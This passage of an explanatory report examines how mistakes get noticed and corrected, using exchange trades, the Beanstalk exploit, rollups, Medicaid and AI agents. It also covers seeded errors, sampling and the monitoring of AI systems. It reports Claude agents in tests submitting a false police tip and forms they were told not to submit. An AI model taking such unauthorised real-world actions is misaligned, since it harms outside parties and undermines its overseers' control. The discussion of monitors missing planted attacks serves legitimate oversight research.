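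Some people who lost money did not have their trades cancelled. NYSE cancelled only trades made before the price limits were in place and at prices beyond a set distance from the reference price. Mondo Visione's *MIAX Pearl Equities Clearly Erroneous Execution Review Of Multiple Trades* (2023) reports that MIAX Pearl, another exchange, reviewed its own trades from the same opening and let them all stand, with no right of appeal. Firms could also seek reimbursement under a separate NYSE rule on system failures, according to BNN Bloomberg's *NYSE Gets Wave of Sell Orders Unleashing Stock Market Chaos*.

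The SEC found that NYSE had no written procedure for monitoring whether its opening auctions had taken place. NYSE settled the case with a $9 million penalty, without admitting or denying the findings, according to Markets Media's *SEC Fines NYSE $9m for Opening Auction Glitch* (2026).

### Beanstalk: a day in public view

Beanstalk, a financial system on the Ethereum blockchain, issued a digital currency meant to be worth one dollar. People who deposited money in it received votes on changes to its software. Anyone with enough votes could post a proposal, and an emergency procedure let a two-thirds majority put it into effect after about a day.

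In April 2022 an attacker posted a proposal that would send Beanstalk's funds to the attacker. The proposal was public for about a day, and nobody stopped it. The attacker then used a single blockchain transaction to borrow around $1 billion in cryptocurrency, deposit it to gain more than two-thirds of the votes, pass the proposal, take the funds and repay the loan. Beanstalk lost about $180 million.

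Beanstalk's users had 48 times as long as an NYSE member gets, but much less to alert them. The attacker held few votes until the last moment, so anyone following the count would have seen a proposal with little support. Recognizing the danger required working out what the proposal would make the software do, which takes skill. Depositors stood to lose a great deal, but their balances showed no loss until the transaction ran.

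Even a user who understood the proposal might not have been able to stop it. The attacker's borrowed votes could defeat any opposition, so the user would have needed someone with the power to block the proposal or pause the system. Beanstalk had also put the waiting period before the vote was complete. A delay between the vote and the payment would have let users see a sudden two-thirds majority before any money moved.

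### Rollups: a week that relies on a few watchers

Ethereum can be slow and expensive, so systems called optimistic rollups process transactions elsewhere and post the results to it. They are "optimistic" because they accept a result unless someone proves it wrong within a challenge period, which lasts roughly seven days on the largest rollups. After that, people can withdraw the money the result assigns to them.

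One honest watcher can be enough to protect everyone. The watcher reruns the transactions, compares the results and challenges the posted one if they differ. Whoever posts a result puts down a deposit, and a successful challenger can receive part of it. A week is plenty of time for a computer to rerun the transactions, but somebody has to pay for the computer and keep it running.

The reward covers that cost only if fraud is common enough. Suppose that checking costs $500 a week and catching a false result earns $100,000. Watching for the reward pays only if

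chance of fraud in a given week × $100,000 > $500.

The weekly chance of fraud must therefore exceed 0.5%, or about one fraud every four years. If ten equally quick watchers compete for the same reward, each can expect to win it a tenth of the time, so the chance must exceed 5%, or one fraud every 20 weeks.

Effective watchers make fraud unprofitable and therefore rarer. Their rewards for catching it then no longer cover their costs, so some stop watching, which can make fraud attractive again. Computer scientists call this the verifier's dilemma. People who review very reliable software all day face a similar problem, but watchers also lose income when there is nothing to find.

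Watchers with their own money at stake have a better reason to keep checking. Some companies charge a fee to pay rollup users immediately, then collect the withdrawal themselves a week later. If the posted result is false, the company may never get its money back, so it has reason to check even without a reward.

A challenge period is also of little use if outsiders cannot challenge a result. OP Mainnet, one of the largest rollups, made users wait seven days for withdrawals long before it opened its challenge system to the public in June 2024. Until then, an outsider who spotted a false result had to rely on the system's operators to act.

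Successful challenges on the major rollups have been very rare. This could be because the watchers deter fraud or because nobody has seriously tried it, so the record is weak evidence of how well the watchers would handle a serious attempt.

### Benefits: the person who loses cover may not know

People on benefits have as much at stake as traders but usually get less information. They have a right to a hearing before welfare payments stop, and to continued Medicaid cover if they ask for a hearing in time, but using these rights depends on a letter they may not receive or understand.

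Someone who misses the letter may notice the loss itself, and how soon depends on the benefit. A missing cash payment shows up on the day it was due. Lost health insurance may go unnoticed until the person next needs care. If someone sees a doctor twice a year on average, at random times, the chance of at least one visit within *t* days is

1 − e^(−2*t*/365).

The chance that a wrongful cut to Medicaid coverage is noticed within 10 days, while the agency may still reinstate coverage, is about 5%. It rises to about 39% within 90 days.

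Medicaid agencies regularly check whether each person still qualifies. Their software first looks in existing records, and if those do not settle the question, the agency sends the person a form. People commonly lose cover because they do not return this form, but if they return it within 90 days of losing cover, they can have their case reconsidered without a new application. This is one of the easier ways to object because they do not have to argue that the agency made a mistake.

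An error that became known in 2023 shows the limits of the reversal period. In about 30 states, software assessed Medicaid eligibility for whole households when it should have assessed each member separately. Children can qualify at higher family incomes than their parents, so the records could show that a child still qualified when a parent did not. The agency asked for a form anyway, and if nobody returned it, the child could lose coverage too.

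States were allowed to resume ending people's Medicaid cover in April 2023, after a pause during the pandemic. The federal Medicaid agency warned them about the software error on 30 August, when the 90-day reversal period had already passed for anyone who wrongly lost cover in April or May. Parents might have noticed that a child was uninsured, but they could hardly have known that the software had applied the wrong test. It took a system review to find the error. In September the agency said that nearly 500,000 people would get their cover back, including people who had never objected.

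### AI agents: 81 days before the police knew

An AI agent can affect an organisation that does not know the agent exists, whereas a person who receives a wrong benefit decision at least has a relationship with the agency. On 18 July 2026 Anthropic was running a test in which its model Claude Haiku 4.5 made up and performed example tasks on randomly selected webpages, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved* (2026). On one page, part of a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, Claude filled in and submitted the tip form, claiming that it might have information about a real case.

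Anthropic found the tip on 28 September, 72 days later, and told the police nine days after that, on 7 October. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that the police called the delay "unacceptable". The tip had done little harm by then. According to KSL's *Anthropic AI model submits false homicide tip to Philadelphia police website*, it was marked as spam and never reached the centre that vets tips, and the police found no sign that anyone had broken into their systems.

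The police could have discarded the tip on any of those 81 days, but nothing prompted them to look for it. Anthropic had a record of the test but did not examine it until September. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that the company started reviewing old test transcripts in July, beginning with cybersecurity tests and leaving lower-risk ones for last. Reviewing a small random sample of the lower-risk tests might have uncovered the problem sooner.

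Anthropic stopped the test on the day it found the tip. According to Novaknown, Anthropic says it told the police as soon as it finished its technical review. The police did not need the full review to find the tip in their records, so a brief warning on 28 September would have given them nine more days to deal with it.

The police case was one of several. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four kinds of unintended action, including submitting sensitive forms on real websites. Anthropic says the cases identified so far had "minimal real-world impact" and that it notified each government agency involved. In one test, Claude was supposed to fill in forms and stop before the final step, but it submitted several. Anthropic attributes this to the model expecting another confirmation page. An agent or the person who designs its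 test can therefore wrongly assume there will be a last chance to cancel.

Late discovery also leaves more time for similar mistakes. Novaknown, relaying other outlets' reports, says that Anthropic's agents submitted 19 incomplete visa applications in August, while the Philadelphia tip was still undiscovered. The government processed none of them. Anthropic has since turned off internet access for all its internal tests until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

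Public documents about AI agents likewise cover recording actions much more than correcting them. Of the 63 documents Shi and DiFranzo examined, 37 clearly showed monitoring traces, such as logs of an agent's actions, but only two clearly showed a way to undo those actions. Just one clearly showed a way for people to challenge an action, and that document was about AI design in general and did not describe an agent system.

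The audit covers only public documentation. Another 28 documents partly described a route for challenges. One researcher did most of the classification, and no independent second coder checked it. The sample is not representative because it favoured documents with a lot of technical detail.

Still, the imbalance matches what happened in Philadelphia. Shi and DiFranzo point out that an operator can have a complete technical record while the affected person has no notice, no reference number for the action and no way to get it corrected. Developers can use logs to reconstruct a mistake, but the affected person does not learn from them that there is something to object to.

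### What the used periods have in common

| Case | Time available | Who could notice | What prompts them to look | Use in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NYSE trades | 30 minutes for members, up to the next day for the exchange | Trading firms and exchange staff | A visible loss or a trading pause | About 4,341 trades cancelled after the January 2023 opening |
| Beanstalk proposal | About a day | Anyone who studied the proposal | No obvious signal | None |
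| Rollup results | Roughly seven days | People who re-run the transactions | Their own routine checks | Successful challenges are very rare |
| Medicaid cuts | Usually at least 10 days' notice | The person losing cover | A letter | Depends on the letter arriving and the person acting on it |
| Medicaid forms | 90 days after cover ends | The person who lost cover | A letter or a refused claim | Too late for some of those affected by the 2023 error |
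| Philadelphia tip | No set period | Anthropic and the police | A review of old transcripts | The police learned of it after 81 days |

Under both the NYSE rules and YouTube's Content ID dispute process, a party who loses money gets a prompt signal and has a simple way to object. These conditions make it possible for people with a reason to object to do so, though uploaders leave most Content ID claims undisputed.

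Each of the other cases lacked at least one of them. Beanstalk's depositors had money at stake but no clear signal and perhaps no way to stop the proposal. Families on Medicaid had a simple form to return, but they could not learn from a letter about a missing form that the software was at fault. In Philadelphia, the police and the victim's family had the most reason to object, but they did not know there was a tip.

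Six cases are too few to show how much each condition matters, and they differ in many other ways. They do show that extra time cannot make up for a missing signal. If the police had been able to discard the tip only within 30 days, that period would have ended six weeks before Anthropic found it. A 60-day period would have ended 12 days before.

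## What makes review happen and work?

A reviewer who approves a wrong benefit decision usually sees no sign of the error, so nobody learns that the review failed, whereas a trading firm that overpays for shares sees the loss within seconds. Organisations can detect failed reviews by planting errors, re-checking samples and recording what reviewers do. They can also change the task, by having reviewers think about a case before they see the software's answer or by helping them find the evidence.

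### Seeded test cases

Airports have the most experience with planted errors. Real bombs are so rare that an airport would learn little about its screeners by waiting for one. Many airports therefore use threat image projection, which adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the scan of a passenger's bag. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button and learns at once whether it was planted. The system records hits and misses, and EU rules require extra training for screeners who score below a set level.

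In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed 1.2 million of these images, which 728 screeners at a European airport saw between 2015 and 2019. The target was to add a threat to 2.9% of bags. The researchers compared screeners' scores on the images with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners caught 79% of the real items. Those who scored one standard deviation higher on the planted images had about 1.5 times the odds of catching a real item, enough to raise a catch rate of 79% to about 85%.

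The planted images were easier to catch than the real items, so a screener who catches 90% of them will probably catch less than 90% of real threats. It also takes many images to tell a good screener from a poor one. Buser and colleagues found that about 100 per person were enough for a rough comparison, but that reaching the reliability they recommend when a low score has consequences took 214 on average. At the airport's rate, a screener would see 100 planted images in about 3,400 bags. A benefits reviewer who handles 40 files a day would need about four months to see 100 planted errors at that rate, so an office can judge its whole team much sooner than it can judge one person.

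Planted errors may also improve detection, because people miss fewer targets when targets are less rare. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had students search screens full of letters for a T or an O. In one experiment, adding seeded trials with feedback raised the catch rate on the ordinary trials from 68.0% to 75.6%, without a significant rise in false alarms. In another, students who saw only one of the two letters in the seeded trials got no better at finding the other. An office that plants only arithmetic mistakes may therefore not help its reviewers notice a missing document.

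Seeds made up about a quarter of the trials in these experiments, far more than at the airport, so the benefit in practice could be much smaller. Other results are less encouraging. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven remedies that Wolfe and colleagues tried. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback raised detection, and they also raised false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that seeded cases did not improve sensitivity over double screening, in which two people check each image. Seeding could still be preferable if sensitivity were equal, because a second reader doubles the work.

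The main worry about seeds is that reviewers learn to recognise the planted items rather than real threats. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 screeners rated 600 planted images and judged 34% to contain visible flaws or an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The share was 65% for images of loose items in a tray and 8% for images of bags. Airports can remove the worst images and replace those that nearly everyone catches. They also need covert tests with real objects, because a screener who learns that a suspicious item was not a planted one may wrongly assume that the bag is safe.

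Seeded tests can also lapse, like any other scheduled review. GAO's *Aviation Security*, a 2016 audit of the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), found that nearly 14% of American airports had submitted no threat-image results in fiscal year 2013. The TSA had switched the images off on some new X-ray machines because of incompatible software and had no process for checking that every airport reported.

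A benefits agency could use the same method by copying an old case whose correct answer it knows, changing one figure, putting the case in a reviewer's queue and withdrawing it before any letter goes out. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)*, published in May 2026, recommends regularly planting anomalies where this would not affect individuals or impair the reviewers' work. The ICO's *Human review* suggests "mystery shopping", in which the organisation deliberately gives reviewers misleading information.

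Convincing errors are hard to make. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) describes a benchmark of 100 errors planted in research papers. The first errors were so basic that AI models found them all immediately. Better errors required deleting text, such as the sentence that explained how the researchers calculated their main measure. An agency could avoid some of this work by reusing real mistakes that appeals have uncovered.

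*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) proposes testing the oversight of AI agents by planting flaws, such as code with a hidden backdoor, and measuring how many get past both the monitoring software and the human reviewers. Developers have tested their monitors this way, but Pistillo and colleagues know of no published test of the employees who review what the monitors flag. Anthropic's dangerous-command experiment tested paid outsiders in an artificial setting. Reviewers who suspect a test may behave differently, so even a well-made test probably overstates how much they normally catch.

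### Sampling

Seeds measure reviewers, while a random sample of finished decisions measures the whole process. If a share *p* of decisions is wrong and the person checking the sample catches a share *c* of the errors they see, the chance of finding at least one error in *n* cases is

1 − (1 − *pc*)^*n*.

The table shows what 300 cases can reveal if 1% of decisions are wrong. Its lowest catch rate, 13.6%, comes from Anthropic's experiment.

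| Catch rate | Chance of finding an error in 300 cases | Cases needed for a 95% chance | Error rate that 300 clean cases rule out, with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 95% | 299 | Above 1.0% |
| 50% | 78% | 598 | Above 2.0% |
| 13.6% | 34% | 2,202 | Above 7.3% |

An office with the weakest checker could examine 300 files, find no errors and still have an error rate of 7%. Doubling the share of errors a checker catches helps about as much as doubling the sample, so a slow, careful check of a few hundred files can be more informative than a quick look at thousands.

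A fixed percentage is a poor guide to sample size. The EDPS gives 10% of decision logs as an example. An office with 300 decisions would review 30, and if 1% of decisions were wrong, even a perfect checker would have only about a one-in-four chance of finding an error. An office with a million decisions would review 100,000, far more than it needs to find an error at that rate. More usefully, the EDPS recommends that samples include different outcomes, such as both approvals and refusals. Otherwise, a sample drawn mostly from approvals could miss a fault that affects only refusals.

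SNAP, the American food-benefit programme, attaches financial consequences to the results of its sample reviews. Every month, states draw a random sample of households, and auditors re-examine the files, interview people again and collect new evidence. The federal government uses the results to estimate each state's payment error rate, the money overpaid or underpaid as a share of all benefits. Under a 2025 law, states with a rate of 6% or more will have to pay part of the benefits themselves from October 2027.

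Reviewing a sample of decisions does little directly for people outside the sample. If 1% of 100,000 decisions are wrong, a perfect check of 300 will correct about three errors and leave about 997. The review helps the other people only if the organisation then looks for the cause of the errors and searches the remaining decisions for the same mistake, as Michigan eventually did with its fraud findings.

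### Judgement before output

Reviewers can avoid being swayed by the software's answer if they record their own first. They then see the software's answer and make a final decision. Cases where the two answers differ need a second look. Ghanem (2026) explains in *Builder, Defender, Breaker* that, statistically, a second check adds most when its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first, and that a person who reads the software's answer before forming a view is no longer an independent check.

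*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) gives some support for keeping the output hidden. It examined 122 questions on which an AI model had low confidence. The model had answered 46 correctly and 76 incorrectly. Help that showed people the model's leading answers made them much more accurate where the model was right, but not meaningfully more accurate where it was wrong. That pattern did not appear when people answered parts of the question without seeing the model's answers.

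A smaller study, *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), had people answer first and rate their confidence from one to five. It analysed 206 cases in which 27 participants had initially disagreed with the AI. Each extra point of confidence was associated with 42% lower odds of switching to the AI's answer. For someone who would otherwise have switched half the time, the rate would fall to about 37%. But everyone in this analysis answered first, so the study cannot show that answering first makes people more independent. Confident people may also stick to wrong answers.

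The method takes time, because the reviewer has to work through the case without a shortcut. At the Superior Court of Los Angeles, staff lawyers have about four minutes to check a debt case, while trained research assistants who followed detailed guidelines took 14.1 minutes on average. Checking 30,000 cases a year would take 2,000 hours at the first pace and about 7,000 at the second. People also tend to dislike extra steps. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) reports that design measures to discourage overreliance have worked, but have often reduced usability and satisfaction.

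Organisations can limit the extra work by hiding the system's output only for high-stakes cases and a random sample of the rest. The EDPS similarly recommends periodic tests of how reviewers decide without the system, and two independent reviewers for decisions with legal or other serious effects. If reviewers do much worse without the output, they probably lack the knowledge or evidence to correct it, and writing down their own answer before seeing it will not help much.

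### Records that prove review

Regulators and courts have had trouble establishing what reviewers did because organisations mostly recorded finished cases. The EDPS recommends recording and analysing all overrides, documenting how often reviewers disagree with one another and measuring their average reaction time. It also recommends limiting the workload for each shift. The ICO expects organisations to log the reasons for each override and the considerations behind the reviewer's final decision, and to document the sample size and the error rate they will tolerate.

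*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes a useful record for work that AI systems produce. For each output, a company would note whether a person reviewed it, what kind of review it was, how much AI helped, and whether any defect was found during the review or later. If reviewers found 30 defects and 20 more surfaced afterwards, the reviewers caught at most 60%, and probably less, since some defects never surface.

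Records should show when a problem was corrected as well as when it was reviewed. Pistillo and colleagues describe an incident at OpenAI in which monitoring software flagged an AI agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person started reviewing it three minutes later. OpenAI stopped the run two and a half hours after that. A record of the review time alone would have left out most of the delay.

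Once people have a reason to look good, they can fake most of these records or meet the target without doing the work.

| Record | How to game it | What would expose this |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent | Leave the file open while doing something else | Poor results on seeded cases |
| Documents opened | Click through them unread | Asking which passage supports the decision |
| Written reasons | Paste standard text or let AI write it | Identical wording across different cases |
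| Override rate | Change trivial or correct decisions | An independent check of the overrides |
| Catch rate on seeded cases | Learn what the seeds look like | New seeds and covert tests |
| Error rate in a sample | Pick easy files or record fewer errors | An outsider who draws the sample and re-decides some cases |

The EDPS lists override frequency as a possible performance indicator. As a target for reviewers, it would be no better than naviHealth's target for agreeing with its software, because it would reward them for changing correct decisions. It becomes informative when compared with an independently measured error rate. Together, the two figures give the maximum share of errors that reviewers could have corrected, as with the Polish job centre clerks.

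Monitoring reviewers in detail could make them defensive, which may be why the EDPS says that failures should lead to a review of the system and not to scapegoating. An employer can follow this advice by using the monitoring records to fix workloads and training first, and judging individuals only when it has enough cases to do so fairly.

### AI help for reviewers

Software can also make a proper review quicker. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues built an assistant for the Los Angeles court's debt cases (*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, 2026). A court gives a default judgment to the party that sued when the other side does not respond. Defendants respond in only 6% of the court's debt collection cases, so the court's own check is often the only one. Court staff rather than software do the checking, but like many reviewers of automated decisions, they have too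 many files and hear from only one side.

The researchers first audited 188 cases in which the court had granted a default judgment to a company that buys unpaid debts. They found that 4% had major defects that should have prevented the judgment, 10% had inconsistencies that should have reduced the amount, and 32% had another type of error, which the company should have had to correct before getting a judgment.

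The assistant uses a language model to search the court papers, about 55 pages per case, for evidence on each legal requirement. It recommends a finding on whether the requirement is met and highlights the relevant quotation or table in the original document. In a controlled study with 66 law students, those with the assistant were 6.0% more accurate on the average requirement and 25.9% faster. The gains were largest on requirements where the students had to search many documents, with errors falling by as much as 62%.

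An assistant could also become one more source that reviewers accept without checking. Worledge and colleagues designed the citations to reduce this risk. Earlier research they cite found that free-form explanations made people rely more on wrong recommendations, while explanations that let people verify the evidence could reduce overreliance. However, the participants were students, not court lawyers, and they had more time than the court's staff do. Nobody has yet shown that the gains last after months of routine use.

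The evidence on food benefits is weaker because it comes from a simulation. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) used audit data on past SNAP errors to compare ways of checking applications before payment. In one method, a statistical model ranks cases by risk and a person searches the riskiest for mistakes. In a second, AI also flags specific discrepancies, such as wages that do not match a payslip. Under the main assumptions, the first method cost about seven times as much as the second.

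Much of that advantage follows from the assumptions. Chohlas-Wood assumed that 80% of the flags would be right, that reviewers would correct 80% of the real errors flagged, and that each flag would take five minutes to check. Reviewers would therefore correct about 7.7 errors an hour (12 × 0.8 × 0.8). Chohlas-Wood also assumed that, without flags, checking one part of a case would take ten minutes and succeed half the time. Reviewers would then correct only three errors an hour, even if every part contained one.

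The advantage held under a wide range of other assumptions, but no state has yet shown that an AI system can flag SNAP errors this well. AI also cannot flag income that an applicant never mentioned, because it isn't in the file. In the simulated combination, reviewers did not search flagged cases for other errors, so a case with a wrong wage and an undisclosed job would have had only the wage corrected. An agency that adopts such a tool should still have people search some cases from scratch, both flagged and unflagged.

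### Who has to show that review works?

These remedies can improve review, but people disagree about what should happen when an organisation cannot show that its reviewers catch errors. Green would require a government agency to justify an algorithm in writing before using it, with evidence that the planned human oversight works and that the algorithm improves people's decisions. The agency would then publish the justification, and could not use the algorithm until the public had reviewed and approved it. Colorado, by contrast, lets employers offer evidence of independent review after a decision.

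Green's proposal would stop agencies from using a reviewer's signature to excuse a bad system. Its supporters need to explain how an agency could get convincing evidence before launch, since laboratory results may not carry over to a busy office. A trial on old cases with seeded errors could help, because nobody's benefits would depend on it, but reviewers may be more careful in a trial than after a year of routine work. The proposal also needs to compare the new system with the existing manual process. If that process makes as many errors as the Los Angeles court did, blocking a better but imperfect system would leave people worse off.

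European regulators are more optimistic. The EDPS says that oversight is no "silver bullet" but that its effectiveness depends on its design, and the checklist sets out conditions such as training, realistic workloads and the authority to halt the system. The EDPS comes close to Green in saying that if a system needs frequent human intervention to avoid harm, an organisation should fix the problem before putting it into production.

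Regulators have not yet said which conditions raise the share of errors that reviewers catch, by how much, or what share is good enough. The EDPS wrote the checklist for EU institutions to assess themselves and says it is not a formal compliance test. An institution could satisfy every item on training and workload while its reviewers missed most errors. The items on planted anomalies and error detection would reveal this, but only if someone set a minimum detection rate and acted when results fell below it.

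Others would leave routine cases to automated checks and reserve human review for plans, exceptions and high-stakes cases. Anthropic has gone furthest in this direction with Claude Code, after its automated check caught far more of the dangerous commands in its experiment than people did. Outside testers at Apollo Research, where Pistillo and colleagues work, also tested the check by planting attacks in recordings of real coding sessions. It missed 12% of these attacks at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

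Ghanem's analysis suggests a problem with this approach, which is that the second model may miss the same flaws as the first. Suppose that an AI model leaves a flaw in 10% of the programs it writes, and that a second model misses 10% of flaws planted by someone else. If their mistakes were unrelated, 1% of programs would go out with a flaw. But if the second model learned from similar data and misses half of the first model's own flaws, 5% would. The second model can therefore score well on planted errors and still miss many of the first model's. Ghanem recommends measuring the difference between the two miss rates, and using other kinds of checks, such as mathematical proofs, where they cover the fault. People would still decide what the system is supposed to do, answer for the results and be able to stop it.

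*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people need to supervise an agent while it works, because checking its finished output does not reliably catch errors and testing beforehand cannot cover everything it might do. Anyone proposing such supervision has to explain how it could be done at scale. Pistillo and colleagues report that monitoring software at Anthropic flags about 100,000 transcripts a week and people read about 50. If a single incident produced 5,000 flags, reading them all at that pace would take nearly two years.

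Supporters of automated checks need to show that people review the cases left to them better as a result. Claude Code's users reject plans far more often than single actions, but nobody has reported how many of the rejected plans were bad or how many bad plans users approved. The exceptions left to people may be the hardest cases, and reviewers who no longer handle routine cases could lose the practice they need to judge hard ones. Developers could plant flaws in plans and exceptions, as Apollo Research did for the automated check, and publish how many of the flaws reviewers catch.
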